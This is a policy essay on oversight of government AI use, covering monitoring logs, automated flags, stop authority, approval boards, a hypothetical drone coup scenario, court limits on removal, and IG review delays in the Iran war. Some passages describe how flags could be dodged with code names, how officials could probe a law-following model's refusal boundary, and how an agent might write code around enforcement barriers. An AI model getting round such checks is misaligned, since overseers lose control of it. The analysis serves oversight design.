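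A log of every action can still be useless if it omits the facts needed to judge whether those actions were legal. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that for many legal questions a record must link each event to a legal category and to facts such as who authorized it. For example, an entry might show that an analyst's model opened 4,000 files, but a judge would also need to know whether these were Americans' private messages and which warrant, if any, covered them. Even a log with these details might not reveal well-disguised misuse.

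Nobody could read all these logs, so Forethought proposes that software flag suspicious behavior and send it to an oversight body. Ideally, this would be something like a congressional committee or the FISA court, which rules in secret on national security surveillance. The software could be an AI system, since running another copy is cheap, as Caputo points out. Often the alternative to AI review is no review at all, even if people might prefer a human reviewer.

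A flag needs to arrive quickly. As a precedent, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, the system US agencies use to send urgent intelligence warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. It is less clear what the recipient of a flag could do. A committee could call witnesses and make the matter public, but giving it a veto would conflict with the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes. A court could order a halt only if Congress had given it jurisdiction over the activity, which the FISA court doesn't have for military operations.

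**Approval by several parties.** The first three layers leave the agency free to carry on. If several parties must agree first, the agency cannot act until they do. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests combining this rule with a cap on how much autonomous force any one person can command and with geofencing, which uses software to keep a weapon out of certain areas. Only a Defense Department directive now governs these weapons specifically, and the department could rescind it at any time. Forethought would prefer rules in statute, and notes that Congress could add them to the defense and intelligence bills it must pass every year.

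The software has to enforce the rule from outside the model. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent may ignore an instruction not to delete files, but it can't use a delete function it has no access to. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent that can write and run its own code might find a way around even this barrier.

Waiting for approval also takes time, and Forethought accepts that its rules might slow the government's adoption of AI, which it considers a serious drawback given foreign competition. To reduce the delay, Nannini and colleagues suggest that the software hold the step that needs approval, along with anything that depends on it, while the agent continues with the rest.

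The reason for ranking stop authority highest is that someone who holds it can react to the unexpected, while approval covers only the actions that somebody thought to list beforehand. The ranking is debatable, because an action goes ahead if the person who could stop it is asleep, whereas an action that needs approval would wait for the approver to wake.

None of these layers looks reliable alone. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies using their most advanced models internally take a "Swiss cheese" approach, stacking imperfect safeguards so that one covers the gaps in another. They would pair a board that oversees decisions about internal use with a technical monitoring team. They also worry that a small group could accumulate power undetected, which is the main worry about a government project too.

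### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse has worked out the two strongest layers in the most detail, for a hypothetical government project to build AGI. Congress would give authority over the project to a civilian-led board of technical experts, who would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. They could be appointed like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five seats that require Senate confirmation, with no more than three held by one party. The safety board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding, like those of the commission that regulates civilian nuclear power.

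The project would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data
- after pre-training, before engineers refine the model's behavior and add safety features
- before anyone uses the finished model inside the project, for research or anything else
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

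At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. If the team couldn't make that case, even because the science didn't exist yet, the project would wait. Nuclear regulators make a similar demand of reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. No comparable method exists for very advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that strict use of safety cases would probably mean pauses.

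The board would need a supermajority to let the project past a checkpoint, such as approving internal use of a new model or resuming training after a pause. It could decide reversible matters, such as a change to reporting requirements, by a simple majority. This would let a minority block the most dangerous steps. If a board of five needed four votes, for instance, any two members could refuse approval even if the president wanted it.

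Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to one designated colleague. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and news of a credible threat would reach the board and a senior executive branch official within several more hours. The board would have the final say on whether training resumed. The President could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur could abuse the staff's power to halt training, and relies on requiring senior approval for longer pauses to limit the damage.

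Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave the strategic use of AI to other officials, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. The proposal addresses the concentration of power only by recommending a contingency plan for an "internal coup" by people within the project. A board with this remit might correctly find a model safe to use and then have no say when a president used it against opponents.

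Congress could extend the board's remit to cover the risk of power concentration. Hastings-Woodhouse says the project might set a separate limit for this risk, which suggests that a safety case could cover it. The technical team might then have to show that no single official could direct the model without others knowing. But the board would have to judge the intentions of elected leaders as well as the behavior of software, which would make it much harder to present its members as neutral experts.

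### One plot, step by step

The use of AI-run forces against domestic opponents is the hardest of the three misuse cases for an IG, so it tests the layers well. Suppose a defense secretary wants to use armed drones to keep legislators out of the Capitol on the day they are due to vote on removing the president. The military already uses the drones abroad, where an AI system controls them, and a geofence stops them from flying armed over Washington.

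Three weeks before the vote, an aide asks engineers to lift the geofence for what the aide calls an exercise. This is the best chance to stop the plot. Lifting the geofence widens the system's permissions, so under an approval rule the request would also go to an official outside the department. That official could ask what the exercise was for and refuse if the answer was vague, as the colonel in Seoul did. A resident observer notified of the change could ask the same question, but the aide could ignore it.

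Ten days before the vote, planners have the AI system map the Capitol's entrances and predict when each legislator will arrive. The log records these requests, and the monitoring software flags them because they combine an armed system with the names of elected officials. A judge would have more than a week to demand an explanation and, if Congress had authorized it, to order the department to ground the drones. But the planners might avoid a flag by using code names or a different system, and the judge might then never learn of the requests.

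On the morning of the vote, the secretary gives the order to launch. If the drones need a second code from someone outside the secretary's chain of command, that person can keep them on the ground. If the secretary has obtained both codes, the only remaining check is an operator with stop authority. The operator would have minutes to suspend the system, and the drones would need to be able to land safely when they lost their authorization. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that kill switches may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. By this point the log is useful only as evidence, and an IG would start with it when reviewing the operation after the vote had failed to take place.

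Most of the opportunities to stop the plot come during the preparations, and they exist only because the secretary has to change something overseers guard. If the drones already had permission to fly over Washington, perhaps to protect the president, there would be no geofence to lift, so overseers would have no early request to refuse. Which actions need approval may therefore matter more than how fast anyone can press a stop button. Who appoints the outside official also matters, because a secretary who could choose or dismiss that person could probably still get the geofence lifted.

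## The case against embedding overseers

Auditors object on professional grounds to an IG's office employing the outside official who could refuse to lift the geofence. They argue that an IG who had approved a request to lift it could not credibly audit what happened next. The office otherwise seems like the natural employer, because it can already see the agency's records and it reports to Congress.

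### An approver can't also be the auditor

IGs' performance audits now follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), under which "management responsibilities that the auditors perform for an audited entity are impairments to independence." GAO considers the resulting threat too serious for any safeguard to fix.

Management, in this sense, includes deciding how to deploy and control an organization's resources. GAO's examples of threats to independence include an auditor who authorizes transactions or votes on a management committee. In another of its examples, external auditors lose their independence if they review and approve changes to employees' data access as part of an organization's internal controls. Approving wider permissions for a language model under the approval rule for AI would be much the same job.

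The rule doesn't prohibit all embedded oversight. GAO lets auditors give routine advice and answer questions during an audit, so a resident observer who only questioned officials and recommended changes could probably stay independent. Running the agency's monitoring software for it would be harder to defend, because auditors may not provide or supervise ongoing monitoring of an organization's internal controls.

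Congress could order an IG to approve AI deployments anyway. Under GAO's standards, auditors who cannot legally refuse such a task must disclose the conflict and qualify their statement that they followed the standards. The IG's later audit would be lawful, but officials criticized in it could easily attack it by citing the disclosed conflict.

The best reply is to give the two jobs to separate organizations. Separating them within the IG's office wouldn't be enough, because GAO treats all the units of an audit organization as one body. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan already uses separate organizations, since a board would approve each step of the AGI project and a special IG would audit it. The IG could also audit the board and check whether its members had read the requests they approved.

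Separation therefore mostly answers the objection, but both bodies would have to recruit from the same small pool of AI specialists. The risk of blurred responsibility described in the Lima Declaration would also remain, because a secretary who misused the drones could point out that the board had agreed.

### A president could fire the approver

Taking the approver out of the IG's office creates a constitutional problem. Someone who decides whether the military may use a weapon is probably exercising executive power, and the Constitution gives that power to the President.

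The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Federal law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, six justices held that this protection violates the separation of powers and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. They concluded that the President must be able to remove officials within his "general administrative control" at will.

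Chief Justice John Roberts easily classified the FTC's work as executive because the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. A board with authority over military AI would struggle to argue that its work is less executive. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority rule would let a minority of the board block a dangerous step, but after *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire that minority.

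The holding concerns removal, though, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress may require a second official's consent before the executive acts. Opponents of an internal veto can still find support in the opinion, where Roberts relies on Alexander Hamilton's view that the executive power belongs to one person and is not subject "to the control and co-operation of others". Requiring a second official's consent to use the drones is a form of such control.

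Roberts left several other questions open. He declined to define the limits of executive power, and noted that some offices only investigate or provide information, which may merely help Congress legislate. He did not decide whether judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court may keep their protection from removal. He also left open the possibility that the Federal Reserve could keep its protection, because of its roots in the early national banks.

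The Court took up the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, and lawyers disagree about what the decision means. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says the decision upholds a narrow limit on removal because of the tradition of independent monetary policy. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, says the administration lost on procedural grounds because it hadn't let the official argue her case. On either reading, a new AI board would have no similar tradition of independence to cite.

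Defenders of embedded oversight can fairly reply that firing someone who refuses doesn't produce an approval. Suppose the statute requires four votes out of five seats, whether or not the seats are full. A president who fired the two members who refused would have three votes left and would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. *Slaughter* doesn't prevent the Senate from refusing. In earlier cases the Court usually struck down only the protection against removal and kept the rest of the statute, so the voting rule might well survive. The scheme would fail if the law let the president fill the seats temporarily, or if a later case found the veto itself unconstitutional. Even then, the president would have to fire two people publicly before the drones could fly.

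The power could instead go to federal judges with life tenure, whom no president can fire. Judges already approve searches and secret surveillance, so this would suit the surveillance case better than the drone case, where they have little experience. Congress could also place observers in GAO, its own audit agency. They could watch and report but not hold a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove. So the layers most likely to survive in court would do the least to stop an operation.

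*Slaughter* could weaken other kinds of oversight too. Goldsmith notes that Trump or Hegseth might have cited it to restrain the Pentagon's IG, whatever the IG statute said. Totenberg, in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, writes that the decision may let presidents fire lower-level experts whom civil service law has long protected. Those experts could include the operators who are supposed to press the stop button.

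### Waiting for a person takes time

Military critics worry more about how long a veto takes to use than about who holds it. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI can cut the time needed to gather and interpret information to almost nothing, but that the whole process still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. On this view, an adversary that lets its machines decide will be orders of magnitude faster.

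The argument is most convincing in cyber defense. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. According to the essay, this average fell to a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. If an AI system can write a patch in minutes, a review the next morning may come too late.

The essay also argues that hurried review is often useless. For example, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign access, it had "digital escorts" in the United States enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering. They could have refused to enter a change but had no basis for doing so, and any scheme that requires a second person's agreement risks the same failure.

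*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly put its error rate at 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account.

The US government has largely favored speed. In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that created a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, argues that the Pentagon turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception by labeling testing, security authorization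 and contracting steps "blockers".

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, goes further. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeats the deadline of about a month. The memorandum lists assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful, as one of its four pillars, and it orders work on standard testing methods. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it gives no office responsibility for assurance and no money for it. The Pentagon's independent testing office had already lost about half its staff.

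Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to faster adoption were overdue for removal, since certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while the models change every few months. They also argue that good testing speeds adoption, because commanders avoid systems they don't trust. This is a fair reply to the claim that review only causes delay. But it applies to tests of whether a system works, and a careful reviewer wouldn't reassure a secretary who planned to misuse one.

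The Cipher Brief essay itself offers a better reply by calling for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. An AI system could patch an isolated computer without approval, since engineers can undo a bad patch. A strike on people would get a slower review, so that the reviewer had time to evaluate it properly.

Reversibility alone doesn't show which decisions need review in advance, so it helps to ask whether a decision is urgent too. Shooting down an incoming missile is irreversible but too urgent for a committee to consider first. Giving a model access to citizens' messages looks reversible, but the harm may not be if somebody uses them for blackmail. Most decisions that would enable misuse aren't urgent. Officials can spend a day considering whether armed drones may fly over Washington, or whether engineers may retrain a model that several agencies use, without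 giving a foreign military much of an advantage. According to the essay, when operators can't check each decision, responsibility moves to the people who set what the system may do. Approval could work the same way, with reviewers considering changes to a system's permissions rather than every use of them.

This reply is weakest in emergencies. During an attack on Washington, the military might need to lift the geofence within minutes. Congress could allow that and have the permission expire after a few hours unless the outside official renewed it. But a secretary plotting against Congress would then have a strong incentive to declare an emergency, and might be able to carry out the plot within those few hours.

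### Officials can learn what passes review

Officials can also study a fixed list of actions that need approval and look for ways around it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) presents a formal model of this danger, in which the procedures that make a government's AI legible to overseers can later help a new leader steer it without triggering a review.

The model has three stages:

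1. Lawmakers and agencies set up safeguards, such as limits on access to the review process and ways to reverse an abusive decision quickly.
2. Institutions acting in good faith decide how much official business to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardize it. They want the extra capacity but worry about who might govern later.
3. A new executive inherits the system. With some probability, this executive is an autocrat.

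The choices in the second stage are linked. If a government sends more cases through the system, its staff can't examine every doubtful one, so it has to rely on standard criteria that either pass or flag an action.

An autocrat can escape the constraints on the office by breaking the rules openly and hoping that enforcement fails, or by staying within the gray areas of the law. Standardized review makes open violations harder because it leaves clear records. But it makes the gray areas easier to exploit, because officials can revise a draft action until the system passes a useful version, and what they learn from one attempt still holds for the next.

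In the model's simplest version, the probability that the quiet method succeeds is

1 − exp(−(μ + ηxs)).

Here *x* is the share of decisions that go through the system, and *s* is the degree of standardization, from 0 to 1. *μ* is the danger that would exist without the system, and *η* gets smaller as safeguards improve. Because *x* is multiplied by *s*, standardization matters most in a government that uses AI review widely.

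Peterson's main result is that standardization can protect a democracy at first and endanger it later. Suppose that *μ* is 0, *η* is 1 and 80% of decisions go through the system. With invented figures for how often open abuse succeeds, the probabilities would be:

| Standardization (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet method succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
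| 0.5 | 15% | 33% | 43% |
| 1 | 5% | 55% | 57% |

The first half of the standardization prevents a lot of open abuse. The second half prevents only a little more, because little open abuse is left to prevent, while quiet abuse keeps getting easier.

Peterson also shows that pressure to modernize can push a government past the danger point before its safeguards catch up. A 30-day deadline for adopting new models seems a good example. Later democratic governments may repair only part of the system, because rebuilding it costs too much.

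The model shows that this could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is. It describes routine administration, such as a regulator that handles thousands of cases, and fits a slow campaign against opponents better than a drone attack. Clear rules might also shrink the gray areas, and Peterson accepts that the reversal could disappear if they did so fast enough.

Peterson's model separates auditability, which helps outsiders see what officials did and always lowers the risk, from standardization, which helps insiders learn what will pass. Peterson doesn't conclude that governments should keep fewer records, since the aim is to gain auditability without too much standardization. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of a request officials can try, keeping those who evaluate an action apart from those who carry it out, and reversing abuses quickly.

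For embedded oversight, this mostly affects the automatic flags. If planners see at once that their request has been flagged, they can try code names until the warnings stop. It would be safer to send the flag only to the judge or committee, and to publish the rules but keep the detection patterns secret. The model is also a reason to keep people in the process. Peterson observes that an executive who depends on many officials faces inconsistent judgments, refusals and leaks, which make a scheme harder to rehearse. For example, the colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace could ask a question that nobody had prepared for.

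### What critics could have instead

Even if these objections are right, Congress could supplement audits by writing the limits into law. That would avoid creating an official for the president to fire. The Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive those limits, because its authority doesn't extend to statutory requirements.

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The figure is based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds understood almost nothing of the situation, and time beyond seven seconds added little to their understanding. Commanders could waive the delay, and it wouldn't apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets. ARI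 concedes that five seconds would be a disadvantage against an enemy that didn't wait.

Such a delay might prevent some mistakes, but it would hardly affect deliberate misuse. A complicit commander could waive it, and a complicit operator would wait five seconds and approve the strike. A flat ban on armed autonomous systems over American cities would be more useful, particularly if software enforced it. Somebody would still have to make sure that engineers didn't remove that software, so a statute reduces the need for embedded overseers but doesn't eliminate it.

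A second alternative is the law-following AI that Forethought supports. It would decline an unlawful order as fast as it could carry out a lawful one, so it would avoid most of the delay. The president couldn't fire it, and it would leave IGs free to audit. It may also be compatible with current policy. The January strategy requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model, and a model that refused only unlawful uses would arguably comply, though the Pentagon might disagree. After Anthropic tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, the June memorandum ordered an end to contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology.

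Peterson's argument also applies to a law-following model. If the model reliably refuses some requests and accepts others, officials could look for the boundary by trying thousands of wordings in an afternoon, without anyone leaking the attempts. The model would also depend on what officials told it. If they said that a court had approved a search, it would need some way to check. Law-following AI therefore seems most useful against plainly illegal orders, such as an attack on a legislature, provided the model can identify the target. It seems weakest where government lawyers have written an opinion that permits the program. Because leaders could have the model retrained, an outside body would have to test it after each update and confirm that the agency was running the tested version.

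Private auditors could do some of that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including the inside of the models, training processes and governance records. Automated monitoring would continue between the main audits, because a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days.

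A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. The precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit publicly traded companies. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that the board members' two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional.

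Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. This seriously limits their ability to find hidden loyalties, because the people who altered the model would be trying to deceive them. Even so, a private auditor who saw the training process would have a better chance of noticing the alteration than an IG who first saw the model when an agency bought it.

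The proposal covers AI companies, not the agencies that use their models, so it would do little about surveillance or the drone plot. It also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for defense. Congress could write that into procurement law, where the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive it. But because the government would have the final say on the auditors' standards, an administration that wanted a model with a hidden loyalty could try to weaken the standards first.

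## How long reviews take and how fast AI-assisted decisions move

How much misuse an overseer can prevent depends on how long the overseer takes to find and report it, and how long it takes to become irreversible. Past IG reports give a fair idea of the first. The second is harder to estimate for frontier AI, but some dates are available from the war with Iran, in which the US military used AI to select targets on a large scale.

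### Four reviews and their dates

Four well-known reviews of national security conduct became public between nine months and almost eight years after the conduct began.

The longest review, conducted jointly by five inspectors general, concerned the surveillance program that President George W. Bush authorized after September 11, 2001. Under the program, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted some communications into and out of the United States without a court order. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) states that the NSA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group, and that the President renewed the authorization about every 45 days.

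The second review covered the FBI's national security letters. The third covered the FBI's applications to the FISA court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's IG found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. In the fourth, the Pentagon's IG examined messages that Hegseth sent in March 2025 about imminent strikes on Yemen. He sent them on Signal, a commercial messaging app, to a group that included a journalist by mistake.

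| Conduct | Began | IG first involved | Public report | Time from start to report | Had it ended by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrantless surveillance program | October 4, 2001 | August 2002, when the NSA's IG got clearance | July 10, 2009 | 7 years 9 months | Yes, in January 2007 |
| National security letters | 2003, the first year reviewed | By March 2006, when Congress ordered the audit | March 2007 | About 4 years | No, though use of exigent letters had dropped |
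| Carter Page applications | October 2016 | By March 2018, when the IG announced the review | December 2019 | Just over 3 years | Yes, in September 2017 |
| Signal chat | March 2025 | By April 3, 2025, when the IG announced the review | December 2025 | Just under 9 months | Yes, within days |

The IGs may have heard of the conduct in the last three cases somewhat earlier than the dates in the third column. The cases are also famous, so they are a poor guide to how long a routine audit takes.

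The Signal review was the quickest, probably because the IG had little to discover. The journalist was the editor of The Atlantic, which published most of the messages within two weeks of the strikes. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a review, and the Pentagon's acting IG announced one on April 3. The office published its report, which covered a single conversation, 245 days later. Eight months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a fairly fast review of a sensitive matter.

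Reviews ordered by Congress took about a year. The law requiring the surveillance review took effect on July 10, 2008, and the five IGs published their report exactly a year later. The audit of national security letters also appeared a year after the law that required it. The NSA Office of the Inspector General dates its own part of the surveillance review from July 10, 2008 to May 15, 2009, a span of 309 days, although it had already been overseeing the program for years.

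In three of the four cases, the conduct had ended before the IG reported publicly, though the reports could still prevent a repeat. Eight days after the Page report, the FISA court ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications more accurate, but the surveillance of Page had ended more than two years earlier.

### Where eight years went

Slow auditing explains only a small part of the delay in reporting publicly on the surveillance program. The public report came 93 months after the first authorization. The NSA's IG was not allowed to know about the program for the first 10 of those months, and the joint review took the last 12. For nearly six years in between, the IG was examining the program, but no law required a public report.

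The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report*, a leaked working draft, offers several explanations for why the IG was not briefed on the program during its first ten months. The agency's general counsel said the President would not allow anyone to brief the IG sooner. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, didn't remember the exact reason but thought it had seemed too early while it was unclear how long the program would last. The IG noted that he had taken the job only in April 2002 and that officials might not have wanted to clear a new or acting IG. The President had authorized the program nine times before the IG learned of it.

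Once cleared, the IG worked somewhat like an embedded overseer. He proposed monthly meetings of the officials running the program, and his office attended them. He found that some NSA employees had unknowingly broken the terms of the President's authorization because the Vice President's counsel had refused to let them see it. He got Hayden to give the employees written instructions, and from March 2003 the agency reported violations to the President's counsel. The IG's office eventually produced 12 reports and 14 of these violation notices.

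This work probably kept the program closer to its own rules, but it did little to test whether the rules were legal. When the IG asked for the legal opinions behind the program in December 2003, the Vice President's counsel answered that the request should come from Hayden. The notifications also went to the White House, which had authorized the program. Technically, the review lag ended with the first notification, about 17 months after the program began, because the President could have stopped the program at any time, but he kept renewing it.

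Justice Department lawyers had more effect. Until May 2003, only one lawyer in the office that wrote the department's legal opinions had access to the program. His successors found serious faults in his analysis. In March 2004 the White House renewed the program without the department's approval, and senior Justice Department and FBI officials considered resigning. The White House then agreed to modify the program. As the Offices of Inspectors General point out, no law required the department to approve the program, but officials valued its approval because it made the program look legitimate.

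That was 29 months after the program began and more than five years before the IGs' public report. It is a good argument for including people whose agreement the leaders want in the decision. It is also a warning, because the White House controlled who could know about the program, which delayed their objections by two years.

The delay also made the final review less complete. The President's former chief of staff, the former Attorney General, the former head of the CIA and two other former officials either declined the IGs' requests for interviews or didn't respond. The NSA's IG asked the White House for records of meetings about the program and had received no answer when the office finished its report.

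Even then, the public got only a summary. The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) used the summary's criticism to argue for releasing the underlying legal opinions. The full report went to congressional committees in 2009 but was entirely classified. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced the release of a partly declassified version years later, after The New York Times sued for it.

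Earlier access and a duty to publish, like the one that now applies to overseas wars, could have cut years from the 93 months, while quicker fieldwork might have cut only a few months.

### The Iran war, day by day

The law's 60-day threshold also delays the duty to publish, which didn't cover the Iran war until the heaviest fighting was over.

US forces began striking Iran on February 28. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. They say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

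| Date in 2026 | Days after the first strikes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 0 | Strikes begin |
| April 7 | 38 | Ceasefire, after some 13,000 strikes |
| April 29 | 60 | The operation reaches the law's threshold |
| May 12 | 73 | The IGs' council designates the Pentagon's IG as Lead IG |
| June 3 | 95 | The press reports the Lead IG's role |
| September 14 | 198 | The Lead IG publishes the first report |

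The June date comes from Brest (2026), *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*. The September date is on the release page, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury (OEF)*. The Pentagon's inspector general now also uses the department's newer name.

The council took 13 days longer than the threshold, but acting on time would have made little difference, because a Lead IG designated on the first possible day would still have started about three weeks after the ceasefire. The report, which disclosed costs and weapons shortages that the administration had played down, came out 76 days after the end of the quarter it covered. That was too late to affect the first 13,000 strikes, but the report could still inform decisions about the rest of the war, because the Department of Defense Inspector General counted naval operations after the ceasefire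 as part of the same mission.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a reviewer needed an hour to check each target properly, 42 reviewers would have had to work around the clock to keep up. Checking all 13,000 strikes afterward at the same rate would take about six working years for one person, or three months for a team of 25. An audit of the whole campaign is therefore quite feasible, but it would come too late to stop any of the strikes.

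Military doctrine already requires checks before each strike. According to Kane and Chaudhry, analysts must positively identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians and weigh it against military necessity, and get a legal review before a commander approves. These checks work only if analysts have time to do them seriously. In the most recent public test, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. It may be much better now, but the Pentagon has no independent way to measure that. The pace is also increasing. Project Maven says it can now produce 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

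The President ordered the campaign openly and AI helped carry it out, so none of this is evidence of misuse. But the dates show how quickly a military can act with today's models, compared with how quickly the law puts an IG to work. An agency that can rank a thousand military sites in a day could presumably rank a thousand of the government's critics just as fast, if it had the data and the orders.

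### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, while a UN mission later reported 157. Most of the dead were children. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

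The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but none of the published accounts suggests that anyone meant to hit a school, so the case looks like an accident rather than misuse. It matters here because people inside the process were supposed to catch such a mistake before the strike, and because an official explanation has taken so long.

Early reports mostly blamed people and old data. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on March 11, one person familiar with the strike said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said there was an arms depot in the same area and didn't know whether officials had confused the two. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on former military leaders, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list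 the US had built over decades. They said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already knew about.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. According to the Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Defense One (2026) likewise describes Claude as one part of a larger system. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to the Air Force Times, and 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier.

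Later accounts gave AI a larger role. In May the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* described a preliminary Central Command assessment, which found that maps hadn't shown the building's conversion to civilian use and that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list. The association still called AI's part in the strike unclear. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary of that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, although the headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call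 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The compound could have been on an old list, and Maven could have recommended it for that reason. The Los Angeles Times reported a detail that fits this reading, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems didn't share data. If so, AI passed on a human error faster than people could catch it. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August, also thought the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a separate AI error. But this explanation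 is a guess until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

According to Semafor's sources, human reviewers would normally have gone over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and would have removed the school if anyone had recognized it. If that happened in this case, people who could have prevented the strike checked the targets in time but missed the school, because they lacked either the information they needed or the time to look for it. An outside approver reading the same files would probably have missed it too.

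The official investigation has been much slower. It began in March, and the military put off a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months, but that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections at the earliest (relayed in Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). The findings were still unpublished as of October 23, which was 237 days after the strike. This was the Pentagon's own investigation and not an IG's, so no independent official could decide when to release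 it.

### A simple model of prevention

A short formula helps to separate the effect of speed from everything else. The chance that oversight prevents an irreversible misuse is

*d* × *s* × *T* / (*T* + *L*).

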